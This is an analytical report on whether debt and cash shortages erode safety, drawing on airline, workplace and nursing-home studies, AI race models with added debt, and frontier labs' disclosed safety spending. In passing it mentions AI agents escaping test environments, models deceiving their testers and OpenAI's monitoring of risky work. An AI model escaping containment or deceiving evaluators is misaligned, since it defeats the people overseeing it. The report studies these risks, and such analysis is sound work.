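Frontier labs have had too few serious accidents to measure whether debt makes them more likely. Airlines, factories and nursing homes have long records of accidents, injuries and deaths, and economists have used these records to test whether companies under financial pressure neglect safety. The main difficulty is that a badly managed company may have both heavy debts and many accidents, even if neither causes the other. An accident can also cause the financial trouble.

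### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Using the earlier margin avoids mistaking a fall in profit caused by an accident for a cause of that accident. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), airlines had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would have meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

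The link grew stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so it does not simply reflect a lasting difference between well-run and badly run airlines. It was strongest at small airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents (hazardous events that stop short of an accident). Large airlines' profits had no clear connection with their accidents. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, may enforce its standards on them more strictly.

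Rose's results concern profit more than debt. When she added a measure of how easily each airline could pay its interest, the results were mixed. Among small airlines, those that could pay their interest more easily reported more incidents.

Cohn and Wardlaw report in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that Dionne, Gagné and colleagues found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (1997). They found it only at airlines with negative equity, which owed more than their assets were worth on paper. That fits the theory that debt distorts owners' choices only when lenders would bear part of the loss.

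Phillips and Sertsios (2011) report in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* that Dionne and colleagues also criticized Rose's use of operating margins. An airline that skimps on safety can report a higher margin until it has an accident. But this would make profitable airlines look more dangerous the following year, and Rose found that they were safer. If anything, this effect would have led her to understate the link between profitability and safety.

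Phillips and Sertsios studied service at 21 airlines from 1997 to 2008. Bad service can cause financial trouble, so they used an instrument, which is something that affects an airline's chance of default but should not directly affect its service. Their instrument was the share of an airline's assets that creditors could recover in a liquidation. Lenders lend more against such assets, which makes default more likely, but owning them does not in itself make an airline lose bags.

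An airline with a 60% chance of default in the next quarter mishandled an estimated 7.7 bags per 1,000 passengers, compared with 5.8 at a healthy airline. The figure fell to 5.3 once an airline was in bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law suspends most payments to creditors while a company reorganizes, and its managers have to convince a judge and their customers that it has a future.

These results depend heavily on the instrument. Without it, the effect of distress on service was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Lost bags are also a poor guide to safety, because passengers notice a missing bag the same day, while a skipped inspection may do no harm for years.

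Accidents may also depend on how close an airline is to its profit target. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit target. One explanation is that managers can close a small profit shortfall by trimming maintenance, but not a large one.

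### Workplaces and products

Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records to the accounts of 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for yearly changes in its industry and state. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

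Debt in later years did not predict injuries, so the injuries probably did not cause the debt. But something else might have changed at the same workplaces at the same time, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against reading this result as strong evidence of cause and effect.

They therefore looked for events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. To make the events comparable, they scaled each result to a change in yearly cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets:

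| Event | Companies affected | Injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer | The size of the gain in cash is an estimate |
| Credit crisis of 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt about to mature | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Swings in oil prices, 2002–09 | Oil producers, at their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% fewer when cash flow rose | Only 19 companies |

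The tax cut and the crisis actually changed cash flow by less than a third of that amount, so their effect on injuries was closer to 2–3%. Each event has weaknesses as evidence, but a single alternative explanation would have to account for all three. The effects of the tax cut and oil prices were also larger at companies with more debt.

The companies hurt by the credit crisis are the closest parallel to a borrower that has to refinance at a bad time. Some had a lot of debt maturing just as lenders withdrew, while others happened to have longer-term debt.

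Companies cut safety spending even though injuries are expensive for them. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the company about $99,000, though this figure rests on many assumptions. Safety spending is easy to cut when cash is short because its benefits come slowly and are hard to prove. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had twice removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets to save money.

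An earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, found that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. Its sample was small, and it did not compare each company with itself over time. Its finding and Cohn and Wardlaw's could still both be right, because a company short of money may keep the precautions that inspectors check and cut others.

Product recalls follow a similar pattern to injuries. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt had more frequent and more serious recalls. Their evidence includes two sudden, industry-wide falls in cash flow, and they also found more recalls at companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began. Recalls are an imperfect measure of product failures because someone has to notice a defect and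 act on it. The study would understate the effect of debt if indebted companies put off expensive recalls, and overstate it if regulators watch troubled companies more closely.

Lenders can also reduce safety when they step in. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examined companies that had broken a loan covenant, which gives lenders more power over them, and found that pressure from lenders to cut costs made the workplaces less safe. This counts against the hope that lenders would make a lab more careful, at least if their covenants concern only its finances.

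### Buyouts of factories and nursing homes

Private-equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and aim to sell them later at a profit, and the purchased company usually has to repay the debt. If debt were the main influence on safety, these buyouts should make companies more dangerous.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, however, found that injuries fell after buyouts of publicly traded companies. Their main sample covers 395 workplaces at 114 companies bought between 1997 and 2007. Injuries per employee fell by 11–15% relative to similar workplaces in the same industry. The improvement began in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth.

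Better safety is a more likely explanation than underreporting, because government inspectors making surprise visits were also 22–29% less likely to find a serious violation. The decline does not come from closing the most dangerous workplaces, because the companies cut jobs mostly at workplaces that were already fairly safe.

Executives told the researchers that the new owners monitored operations more closely and sometimes accepted lower profits for the first two years. One former private-equity executive said of this patience, "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Injuries also fell more at companies that had many short-term shareholders or were followed by many stock analysts before the buyout. Both findings fit Stein's theory that managers of public companies sacrifice long-run value to protect the current share price. However, executives have a reason to describe their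 own buyouts favourably, and analysts tend to follow large companies, which may differ in other ways.

Injuries fell after private-equity firms bought public companies, but they fell less where the buyout added more debt. Debt therefore seems to have worked against safety, although the researchers had debt figures for only some of the companies and the result was barely statistically significant. The benefits of new management apparently outweighed the harm from the debt, but the private-equity firms may also have picked companies that were about to improve. Injuries did not change after buyouts of companies that were already private, though that sample had only 108 workplaces.

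Results were much worse in nursing homes, where Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, found that private-equity ownership raised patient deaths by 11%. Staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* reports that the data cover more than 7 million patients from 2005 to 2017 and count deaths during the stay and the following 90 days.

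The researchers compared the same homes before and after a purchase. Private-equity homes also admitted healthier patients, which would hide a decline in care, so the researchers used distance as an instrument, as an earlier version of the paper by Gupta and colleagues explains. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and how close they live to a particular home should not affect how ill they are.

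After a buyout, a home's interest payments rose by about 325% and its lease payments by 75%, while its cash fell by about 38%, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, an advocacy group that summarized an earlier version of the research. But the buyouts also brought in new owners with different goals, so the study cannot show how many of the deaths were due to debt.

Other studies of nursing homes reached different conclusions. Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* reports that the American Investment Council, which represents private-equity firms, pointed to a 2018 paper that found no worse performance and a 2020 paper that found fewer Covid-19 outbreaks. Prusynski, Humbert and Mroz (2023), in *Skilled Nursing Facility Changes in Ownership and Short-Stay Medicare Patient Outcomes*, studied sales of all kinds at 11,004 homes and found that homes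 with poor staffing were more likely to change hands, so bad care may lead to a sale rather than result from it. Comparing each home with its own past, as Gupta and colleagues did, deals with this problem unless the home was already getting worse before the sale.

Research since 2024 has not settled whether private-equity ownership harms patients. In *Care or Profit?*, Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues (2025) searched for studies of private equity in American nursing homes and found only 12 that met their criteria. Research cited in *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* found that adverse events in hospitals, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4% after private-equity purchases. But *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* notes that other studies found lower mortality among some patients.

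### Why the results differ

Access to cash explains the pattern better than the amount of debt:

| Study | Companies | Cash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Small airlines with low profits | Probably short | More accidents |
| Phillips and Sertsios | Airlines near default | Short | More lost bags |
| Phillips and Sertsios | Airlines in bankruptcy | Most debt payments suspended | Fewer lost bags |
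| Cohn and Wardlaw | Companies with debt due in the crisis | Short | More injuries |
| Cohn and colleagues | Public companies after buyouts | Some owners accepted lower profits | Fewer injuries |
| Gupta and colleagues | Nursing homes after buyouts | Down by about 38% | More deaths |

Phillips and Sertsios reject the idea that a shortage of cash alone explains their results. Airlines near default also cut their fares by an estimated 28%, which does not require cash. They think such airlines care less about the future because lenders would bear much of the loss. But lower fares can also fill seats and bring in cash quickly, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

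Debt's effect on quality also depends on whether customers can see that quality. A company gains from skimping only until customers notice, and Phillips and Sertsios compare skimping to taking an involuntary loan from customers. Cohn and colleagues cite research finding that restaurants' health ratings improved after private-equity buyouts. Diners who see a bad rating can eat elsewhere, but a nursing-home patient may be unable to judge the staffing and too ill to move.

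A regulator can limit the damage by setting a minimum standard, but only if someone enforces it. Rose gives minimum standards as one explanation for the steadier record of large airlines. Nursing homes also had care standards, but their compliance fell after buyouts.

### What carries over to AI

Companies in these studies most often neglected safety because they were short of cash, and Anthropic is not. Its debt is about 6% of its equity value, or about 27% of its cash and financed equipment combined, even counting Broadcom's notes and the loans on the chips and buildings Anthropic leases. If accidents rose with debt at the rate Cohn and Wardlaw found for injuries, those figures would imply roughly 1.5% and 7% more accidents. Nobody knows whether the rate for AI would be similar, but these studies give little reason to expect Anthropic's present debt to cause a collapse in safety. A shortage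 of cash after 2027 would be more concerning.

The evidence applies more directly to the heavily indebted companies that supply computing, but mostly to injuries among their construction workers and technicians.

Even a large effect of debt on AI accidents would be hard to detect. Rose's data included about 980 airline accidents, yet the margin of error on her main estimate just included zero. Researchers could instead study near misses, such as an AI agent escaping from a test environment. The airlines in Rose's sample had nearly 30 times as many incidents as accidents. But careful companies may report more of their incidents, so a lab that disclosed many escapes might be safer than one that disclosed none. Among large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents.

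AI also differs from these industries in who gets hurt. Workers can demand higher pay for a dangerous job and passengers can choose another airline, so employers and airlines lose money when they are careless. People outside a lab have much less influence over it, so a lab that cared only about profit would spend little on protecting them and have little to cut. Labs that spend more out of conviction have more to cut. Companies short of cash cut even precautions that would have paid for themselves, so they should find it easier to cut spending that mainly protects strangers.

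Cuts to safety staff could also last longer in AI. A nursing home that recovers financially can hire more nurses, but few people know how to investigate whether an advanced model is deceiving its testers. A lab that dismissed these specialists might lose them to a rival, which would gain some of what the lab lost unless it was cutting staff too. Managers who understood this might protect their safety teams in a short downturn.

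Madsen's result implies that even a lab with plenty of cash could come under pressure. If Anthropic were just below one of the revenue targets tied to its funding from Google, it might be tempted to release a model a few weeks early.

A lab's customers can judge a model's code more easily than they can judge how hard the lab has looked for dangerous behaviour. A lab under pressure would therefore probably keep its products reliable and complete any tests the law required, just as the indebted companies that Filer and Golbe studied may have followed the rules that inspectors checked. It would be more likely to cut open-ended research into dangers that no test yet covers.

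## How one firm's debt changes its rivals' behaviour

Because labs are racing one another, debt at one lab could make a debt-free rival less careful too. By contrast, an airline that skimps on maintenance gives its competitors little reason to do the same. Economists have studied AI races and how debt affects competition, but rarely the two together.

### A race without debt

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

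A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so *e* measures how much it minds losing. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

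*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, and a team's own precautions matter only if it wins. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.75, the chance of disaster is 33% with two teams, 56% with three and 73% with five. Information can make the race more dangerous. If two teams knew each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 33% to 56%, because a team with a narrow lead would cut safety to keep it.

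*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each expects to be worse off if it achieves AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), yet all of them keep racing. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

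Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, they may spend part of the extra money on safety and reduce the risk. Borrowing could therefore make a race between two or three labs safer, if the need to repay did not change their incentives.

Adding competitors sometimes reduces danger rather than increasing it. In a model by Polborn (2025), extra players reduce recklessness, and the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can reduce danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

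### When a promise to go slowly pays

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can gain by committing to a slower and safer pace, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. But they may not slow down much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs with assumptions taken largely from an AI Futures Project scenario. If the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A rule binding all three would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

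Financing could affect this choice through the discount rate, which measures how much less a company values a dollar next year than a dollar today. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. If AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race when the danger is low but may hold back when it is high, even without an agreement. A lower discount rate makes holding back easier to sustain. Expensive borrowing would have the opposite effect if it made a lab more eager for early income.

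Gan's figures give a rough idea of the size of this effect. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. When the probability of catastrophe is small, the cumulative hazard is close to it. Competition for the prize accounts for about 7.5 of those points. The rest comes from discounting at 3% a year, and is three times what it would be if each lab bore all of the harm rather than a third of it. If the labs discounted at 9%, the rate on Broadcom's notes, the required reduction would rise by 1.5 points. Costly finance would speed up the race, but by only about a fifth as much as competition does.

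A promise to slow down also has to be believable. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm would stop if its rival did, but suspects that the rival may be one that never stops. When trust is low enough, both race until disaster. Large fixed commitments could add to that suspicion, since a rival that sees how much Anthropic owes for computing may doubt that the company could keep a promise to pause. Anthropic's cash makes such a promise more credible for now.

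### Why indebted owners compete harder

*Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (Brander and Lewis, 1986) applies risk shifting to competition between two firms. When an indebted firm does badly, its lenders take whatever it earns, so its owners plan for the outcomes in which it does well. The paper compares the firm to a football team that is losing late in a game and takes chances it would normally avoid. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among players of a simplified AI race. This finding is tentative because it came from exploring the results, not from testing a prediction made in advance.

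Suppose two labs sell the same AI service. If demand is strong, each unit earns a profit of 105 minus the total number of units the two labs sell. If demand is weak, it earns 75 minus that total. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the labs must choose how much to sell before they know which will happen. (Economists often teach the theory with this kind of demand, as Spiegel, in *Corporate Finance*, does.)

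Labs without debt plan for 90, the average of 105 and 75, and each sells 30 units. If the first lab owes 600, its owners plan for strong demand and sell 40. This lowers the profit on each unit, so the second lab cuts its sales to 25.

| Labs that owe 600 | First lab sells | Second lab sells | First lab's average profit | Second lab's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
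| First only | 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Both | 35 | 35 | 700 | 700 |

These profits are before debt repayments, so owners and lenders share them. Each lab gains by borrowing, whether or not the other does, but when both borrow, both earn less than if neither had. Lenders would prefer lower sales, because they lose money when demand is weak and the lab has sold too much. Brander and Lewis noted that shareholders might earn more if lenders ran every firm in the industry, though no firm would want to be the only one to hand over control.

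The effect depends on a real chance of default, so it hardly applies to Anthropic today. Brander and Lewis set aside a related effect that fits labs better, in which a firm invests in something that makes extra output cheaper. Suppose the average of 90 in the example is 105 from customers minus 15 for computing. A lab with a take-or-pay contract must pay for 40 units of computing whether or not it uses them, so it treats them as free. It plans for 105 instead of 90 and sells 40 units, and its rival, which pays only for the computing it uses, cuts its sales to 25, as in the second row of the table. Such contracts can therefore make a lab compete harder even when it has no debt and plenty of cash.

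### Attacking a rival that depends on investors

A company with cash can also exploit a rival's dependence on outside money. Investors often threaten to stop funding a company that performs badly, which encourages its managers to work hard and report profits honestly. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, pointed out that the threat gives competitors a reason to make the company perform badly. Investors can discourage such attacks by promising more patient funding, but then managers have less to fear from doing a poor job, so the best contract is a compromise between deterring rivals and disciplining managers.

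Suppose a price cut would cost a rich lab $3 billion, and the lab would gain $10 billion if a poorer, indebted rival lost its funding and left the market. The cut is worth making if it raises the chance of the rival leaving by more than 30 percentage points. The rich lab could also put pressure on the rival by releasing a better model early, which would leave less time for testing. So a lab's debt could speed up the race even if that lab wanted to slow down.

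Anthropic has some protection against this. The revenue targets tied to its funding from Google are secret, so rivals cannot tell how much business they would have to take.

### When debt makes competition gentler

Evidence from supermarkets goes against Brander and Lewis's main prediction. In *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition*, Judith Chevalier (1995) studied American chains that took on heavy debts through buyouts in the late 1980s. When a chain announced a buyout, the share prices of its local rivals rose. Competitors were also more likely to open or expand stores in cities where many existing chains had gone through buyouts. Investors and competitors apparently expected indebted chains to compete less aggressively.

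In a companion study, Chevalier found that prices rose after a buyout where the chain's rivals also had heavy debts, so shared debt softened competition. Where the rivals had little debt, prices tended to fall, which fits Bolton and Scharfstein's theory that they were trying to drive the indebted chain out.

A shortage of cash helps explain the softer competition. Low prices win customers who bring in profit later, but a chain that must pay its lenders this month may have to charge more now and lose those customers. Povel and Raith (2004) list a 1996 model by Chevalier and Scharfstein among those in which debt makes firms less aggressive, and cite work by Showalter in which debt can make them more or less aggressive. If firms compete on price, owners who plan only for strong demand may raise prices, because customers will pay more when demand is strong.

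The original theory's prediction also reverses if extra effort raises profits most in bad times. Brander and Lewis's example was advertising, which may do little when customers are already eager to buy. In *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly* (1988), they found that when bankruptcy costs are proportional instead of fixed, more debt first lowers a firm's output and then raises it.

Training the next model costs a lab money now and brings in customers later, as low prices do for a supermarket. A lab with debts and plenty of cash might therefore race harder. One with the same debts and no cash would have to train less, though it could still rush out the model it had already built.

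### Combining debt, speed and safety

There seems to be no published model in which racing labs choose both how much to borrow and how much care to take. The closest is *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It models firms that use debt to compete for a few dominant positions, and estimates that they invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times the efficient amount where demand responds less to price. The paper cites Brander and Lewis as well as Bolton and Scharfstein, but its results concern investment and financial crashes, not safety.

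Adding debt to Armstrong and colleagues' model is one way to fill the gap, though the result is an inference and not a published finding. Suppose each lab owes *D*, where its own success is worth 1. Its owners keep 1 − *D* if the lab wins safely, 1 − *e* − *D* if a rival does, and nothing after a disaster. Losing now costs them a larger share of what they could have won, so *e* rises to *e* / (1 − *D*), up to a maximum of 1. Until it reaches that maximum, safety is

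*s* = μ(1 − *D*) / (*en*)

With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.75, as before, the chance of disaster becomes:

| Number of labs | No debt | Each lab owes 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 56% | 67% |
| 5 | 73% | 80% |

If only one of two labs owes 0.25, it cuts its safety level from 0.67 to 0.57. The lab without debt also cuts its level, from 0.67 to 0.62, because it is now less likely to win, which makes its precautions matter less, and because a win by its less careful rival is worth less to it. The chance of disaster rises from 33% to 41%. In Brander and Lewis's model, by contrast, the debt-free firm responds by selling less. A real debt-free lab could both sell less and hurry its research.

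If three labs each owed 0.06, close to Anthropic's ratio of debt to equity value, the risk would rise only from 56% to 58%. Adding a third lab to a race between two raises the risk by 22 percentage points, so easy credit may do more harm by bringing in new competitors than by making existing ones careless.

These results depend on different assumptions:

| What leverage affects | Likely effect | Main assumption | What would reverse it |
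|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster | Speed pays off most when demand is strong, and the lab has cash | A shortage of cash for training |
| Care | Less | Owners lose everything in a disaster, with or without debt | Lenders who can require safety tests |
| Number of racers | More while credit is easy | Lenders will fund newcomers | A credit contraction, or attacks by richer rivals |

The assumption about speed seems reasonable for AI, since a better model earns most when many customers want one. The assumption about care is weaker, because a disaster might destroy only one lab, and a careful rival could then gain from it.

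### Profits, markets and the state

| Main source of money | Can a rival cut off its funding? | What happens when lenders withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| Profits from other businesses (Google DeepMind) | Hardly | It continues if its parent is willing |
| Shares, loans and suppliers' money (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Yes, once its cash runs low | It cuts spending or looks for quick revenue |
| A government (some Chinese developers) | No, unless the government gives up | It continues if the government is willing |

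A lab with a rich parent is the most likely attacker in Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, because it can afford to lose money for longer than its rivals. It can also wait longer, so the same money could make it either more aggressive or more patient. The parent's choice may depend on whether it thinks a rival's AI threatens its main business.

The line between the first two groups is blurring. BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) predicts that companies will fund more of their AI investment with debt as their needs outgrow their operating cash flow. Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* reported recognized leverage of only 0.2% to 6.8% at eight very large companies in mid-2026, but found that off-balance-sheet obligations raised their debt burden by nearly 150% on average. Most of these companies are still far from default, so they have little reason to take the gambles that Brander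 and Lewis describe.

Some Chinese developers do not depend on the state. Alibaba can draw on its other businesses, and several start-ups rely on private investors. A developer with firm state support would be hard to drive out by cutting prices and would not have to hurry to satisfy lenders. But its managers might take risks because they expected a rescue, and its government might hurry for military or political reasons. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models governments that race even though a catastrophe would hurt them all, and concludes that they stop only if developers bear enough of the loss.

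Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fair Observer attributes this strategy partly to their restricted access to hardware. Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab publishes all its discoveries at once, so nobody can get ahead and the race slows to the pace it would have under a common rule. Real releases come some time after the discoveries and leave out some research, so they mostly help followers catch up. A credit contraction that hit American labs harder than Chinese ones would also narrow the American lead. The American labs would then have less money for safety and more reason to hurry.

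### Shared suppliers and backstops

Rivals also affect one another through shared suppliers and financiers. Broadcom backs most of the debt on Anthropic's leased chips and hopes to finance computing for OpenAI too. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom might have less money to support OpenAI's leases, and a forced sale of Anthropic's racks could lower the value of other chips that lenders hold as collateral. *The AI investment race* finds that one company's failure can spread to others, especially when a few companies dominate the network.

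If one lab broke its long-term contracts, the damage could spread even to labs that share no supplier with it. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* describes such contracts as a kind of credit, because they raise companies' valuations and so let the companies borrow more to build more. After one lab broke its contracts, lenders might trust other labs' contracts less and lend less against them.

These ties make an attack on a rival less attractive. In the earlier example, suppose the poorer lab's failure would also cost the rich lab $5 billion through higher borrowing costs and trouble at shared suppliers. The rich lab would then gain only $5 billion from the failure, so a $3 billion price cut would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of failure by more than 60 percentage points. Either lab could still race for other reasons.

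A supplier's debt can also speed up the race. An indebted neocloud has the same reason to sell more as the indebted lab in the example, and the extra supply lowers the price of computing for every lab. A lab with no debt would then train larger models because its supplier had borrowed. However, Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, which reduces CoreWeave's need to cut prices.

Backstops and circular financing can also keep a weak lab in the race. Google, for example, has financial reasons to support Anthropic even though the two compete. Such support could be bad for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which doesn't include debt, the risk of disaster falls from 56% to 33% when the number of labs drops from three to two. But the model treats all labs alike, and support could be good for safety if it saved the most careful lab.

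## How much labs spend on safety and who pays for it

Outsiders would struggle to notice if a lab cut its safety work, because they rarely know how much it was spending before. Anthropic and OpenAI have each released one useful figure, but Anthropic's covers safety research and OpenAI's covers monitoring, so we can't tell from them which company spends more on safety.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

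Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. It published the estimate on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The publication came days after Amodei first called for an industry slowdown, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic tracks computing partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

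The estimate is conservative. Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also left out the computing for its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. The method is a prototype that outside evaluators have yet to verify. The estimate also covers only one week, which may have been unusual. For example, a large training run that week would have lowered the safety share.

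Computing is also only part of the cost of safety work. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing than frontier training does. Twenty people studying how a model might deceive its testers could cost millions of dollars in salaries and barely affect the 6%. The same is true of the roughly 150 product engineers Anthropic moved to security and reliability work.

News reports disagree about what another figure in the same post, 12%, measures. IT之家 took it to be safety's share of the computing used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took it to be AI-driven research's share of all research computing, in which case it would not measure safety work. The reports agree on the 6% figure.

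If July's share was typical, safety research used roughly $580 million of the $9.7 billion that Kahn gives for research and new models in the first half of 2026. That is between 4% and 5% of Anthropic's computing for research and customers combined.

In August, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A training run that would cost $1 billion without monitoring costs about $1.2 billion with it, so monitoring makes up about a sixth of the total. The increase in OpenAI's total computing bill depends on how much of its computing the system covers. If it covered half, the bill would rise by about 10%.

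A lab with no spare chips has to fit the extra 20% for monitoring into its existing capacity, which leaves a sixth less for the research itself. So this monitoring may slow OpenAI's progress as well as cost it money.

Other labs are harder to assess. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the computing capacity of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, but its totals combine research, training and service to customers, so nobody can use them to work out what share of its computing capacity a lab devotes to safety.

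Some websites give percentages anyway, but these are not reliable enough to use as evidence. *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, for example, puts safety at 5–8% of Anthropic's costs, or $400–700 million a year, and at 1–3% for its competitors. The first range does not confirm Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research computing rather than of all costs. The page also lists staff as a separate cost, so it is unclear whether the safety figure includes safety researchers' pay. Labs have no common definition of safety spending, so comparisons between them are worth little.

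### Why a share can rise while spending falls

Suppose a lab has 10 units of research computing and gives safety 6%. It then loses half its computing and protects its safety team as well as it can:

| | Research computing | Safety share | Safety computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 10 | 6% | 0.6 |
| After the cut | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| If the lab had doubled in size instead | 20 | 4% | 0.8 |

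After the cut, the lab could truthfully announce that safety's share had risen by two thirds, even though it was doing less safety research. In the last row, critics could truthfully say that the share had fallen by a third, even though the amount had grown. The share shows what a lab prioritizes, and the amount limits which experiments its researchers can run. A lab under financial pressure has a reason to publish whichever looks better.

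The same distinction applies to OpenAI's best-known promise. In 2023 it pledged to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Because that amount was fixed, it would equal 2% of OpenAI's total capacity if that capacity later grew tenfold.

In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team that was to use this computing, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing. Fortune, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team had never received close to the promised 20%. OpenAI was growing quickly and raising money easily at the time, so a lab can favor other work over safety even when credit is not contracting.

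Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, though the 6% excludes salaries, which research budgets include.

Regular audited reports would make such promises easier to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed them as part of a plan to slow AI by moving computing away from capability research. In its hypothetical example, capability research falls from 64% of a lab's computing to 19%, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11% and computing for customers rises from 19% to 51%. If the lab's total computing also fell by nearly two thirds, the 11% would be no more computing than the original 4%.

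The reports would therefore need totals as well as shares. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors must check how much computing power a company has, mainly because the company could otherwise do forbidden research on hidden chips.

Deciding what counts as safety research is harder than counting chips. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather label some harmless work as capability research than miss some capability research. That makes sense for limiting capability research, but using the same approach to measure safety spending would understate it.

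Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish a breakdown every two weeks and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects they classed as unrelated to capability. They think thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That error hardly matters for a category that takes 64% of a lab's computing. But if it means 6% of all computing, it is more than Anthropic used for all its safety research that week.

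### Which safety work is easiest to cut

The easiest work to cut brings in no revenue, satisfies no law and would not be missed for years:

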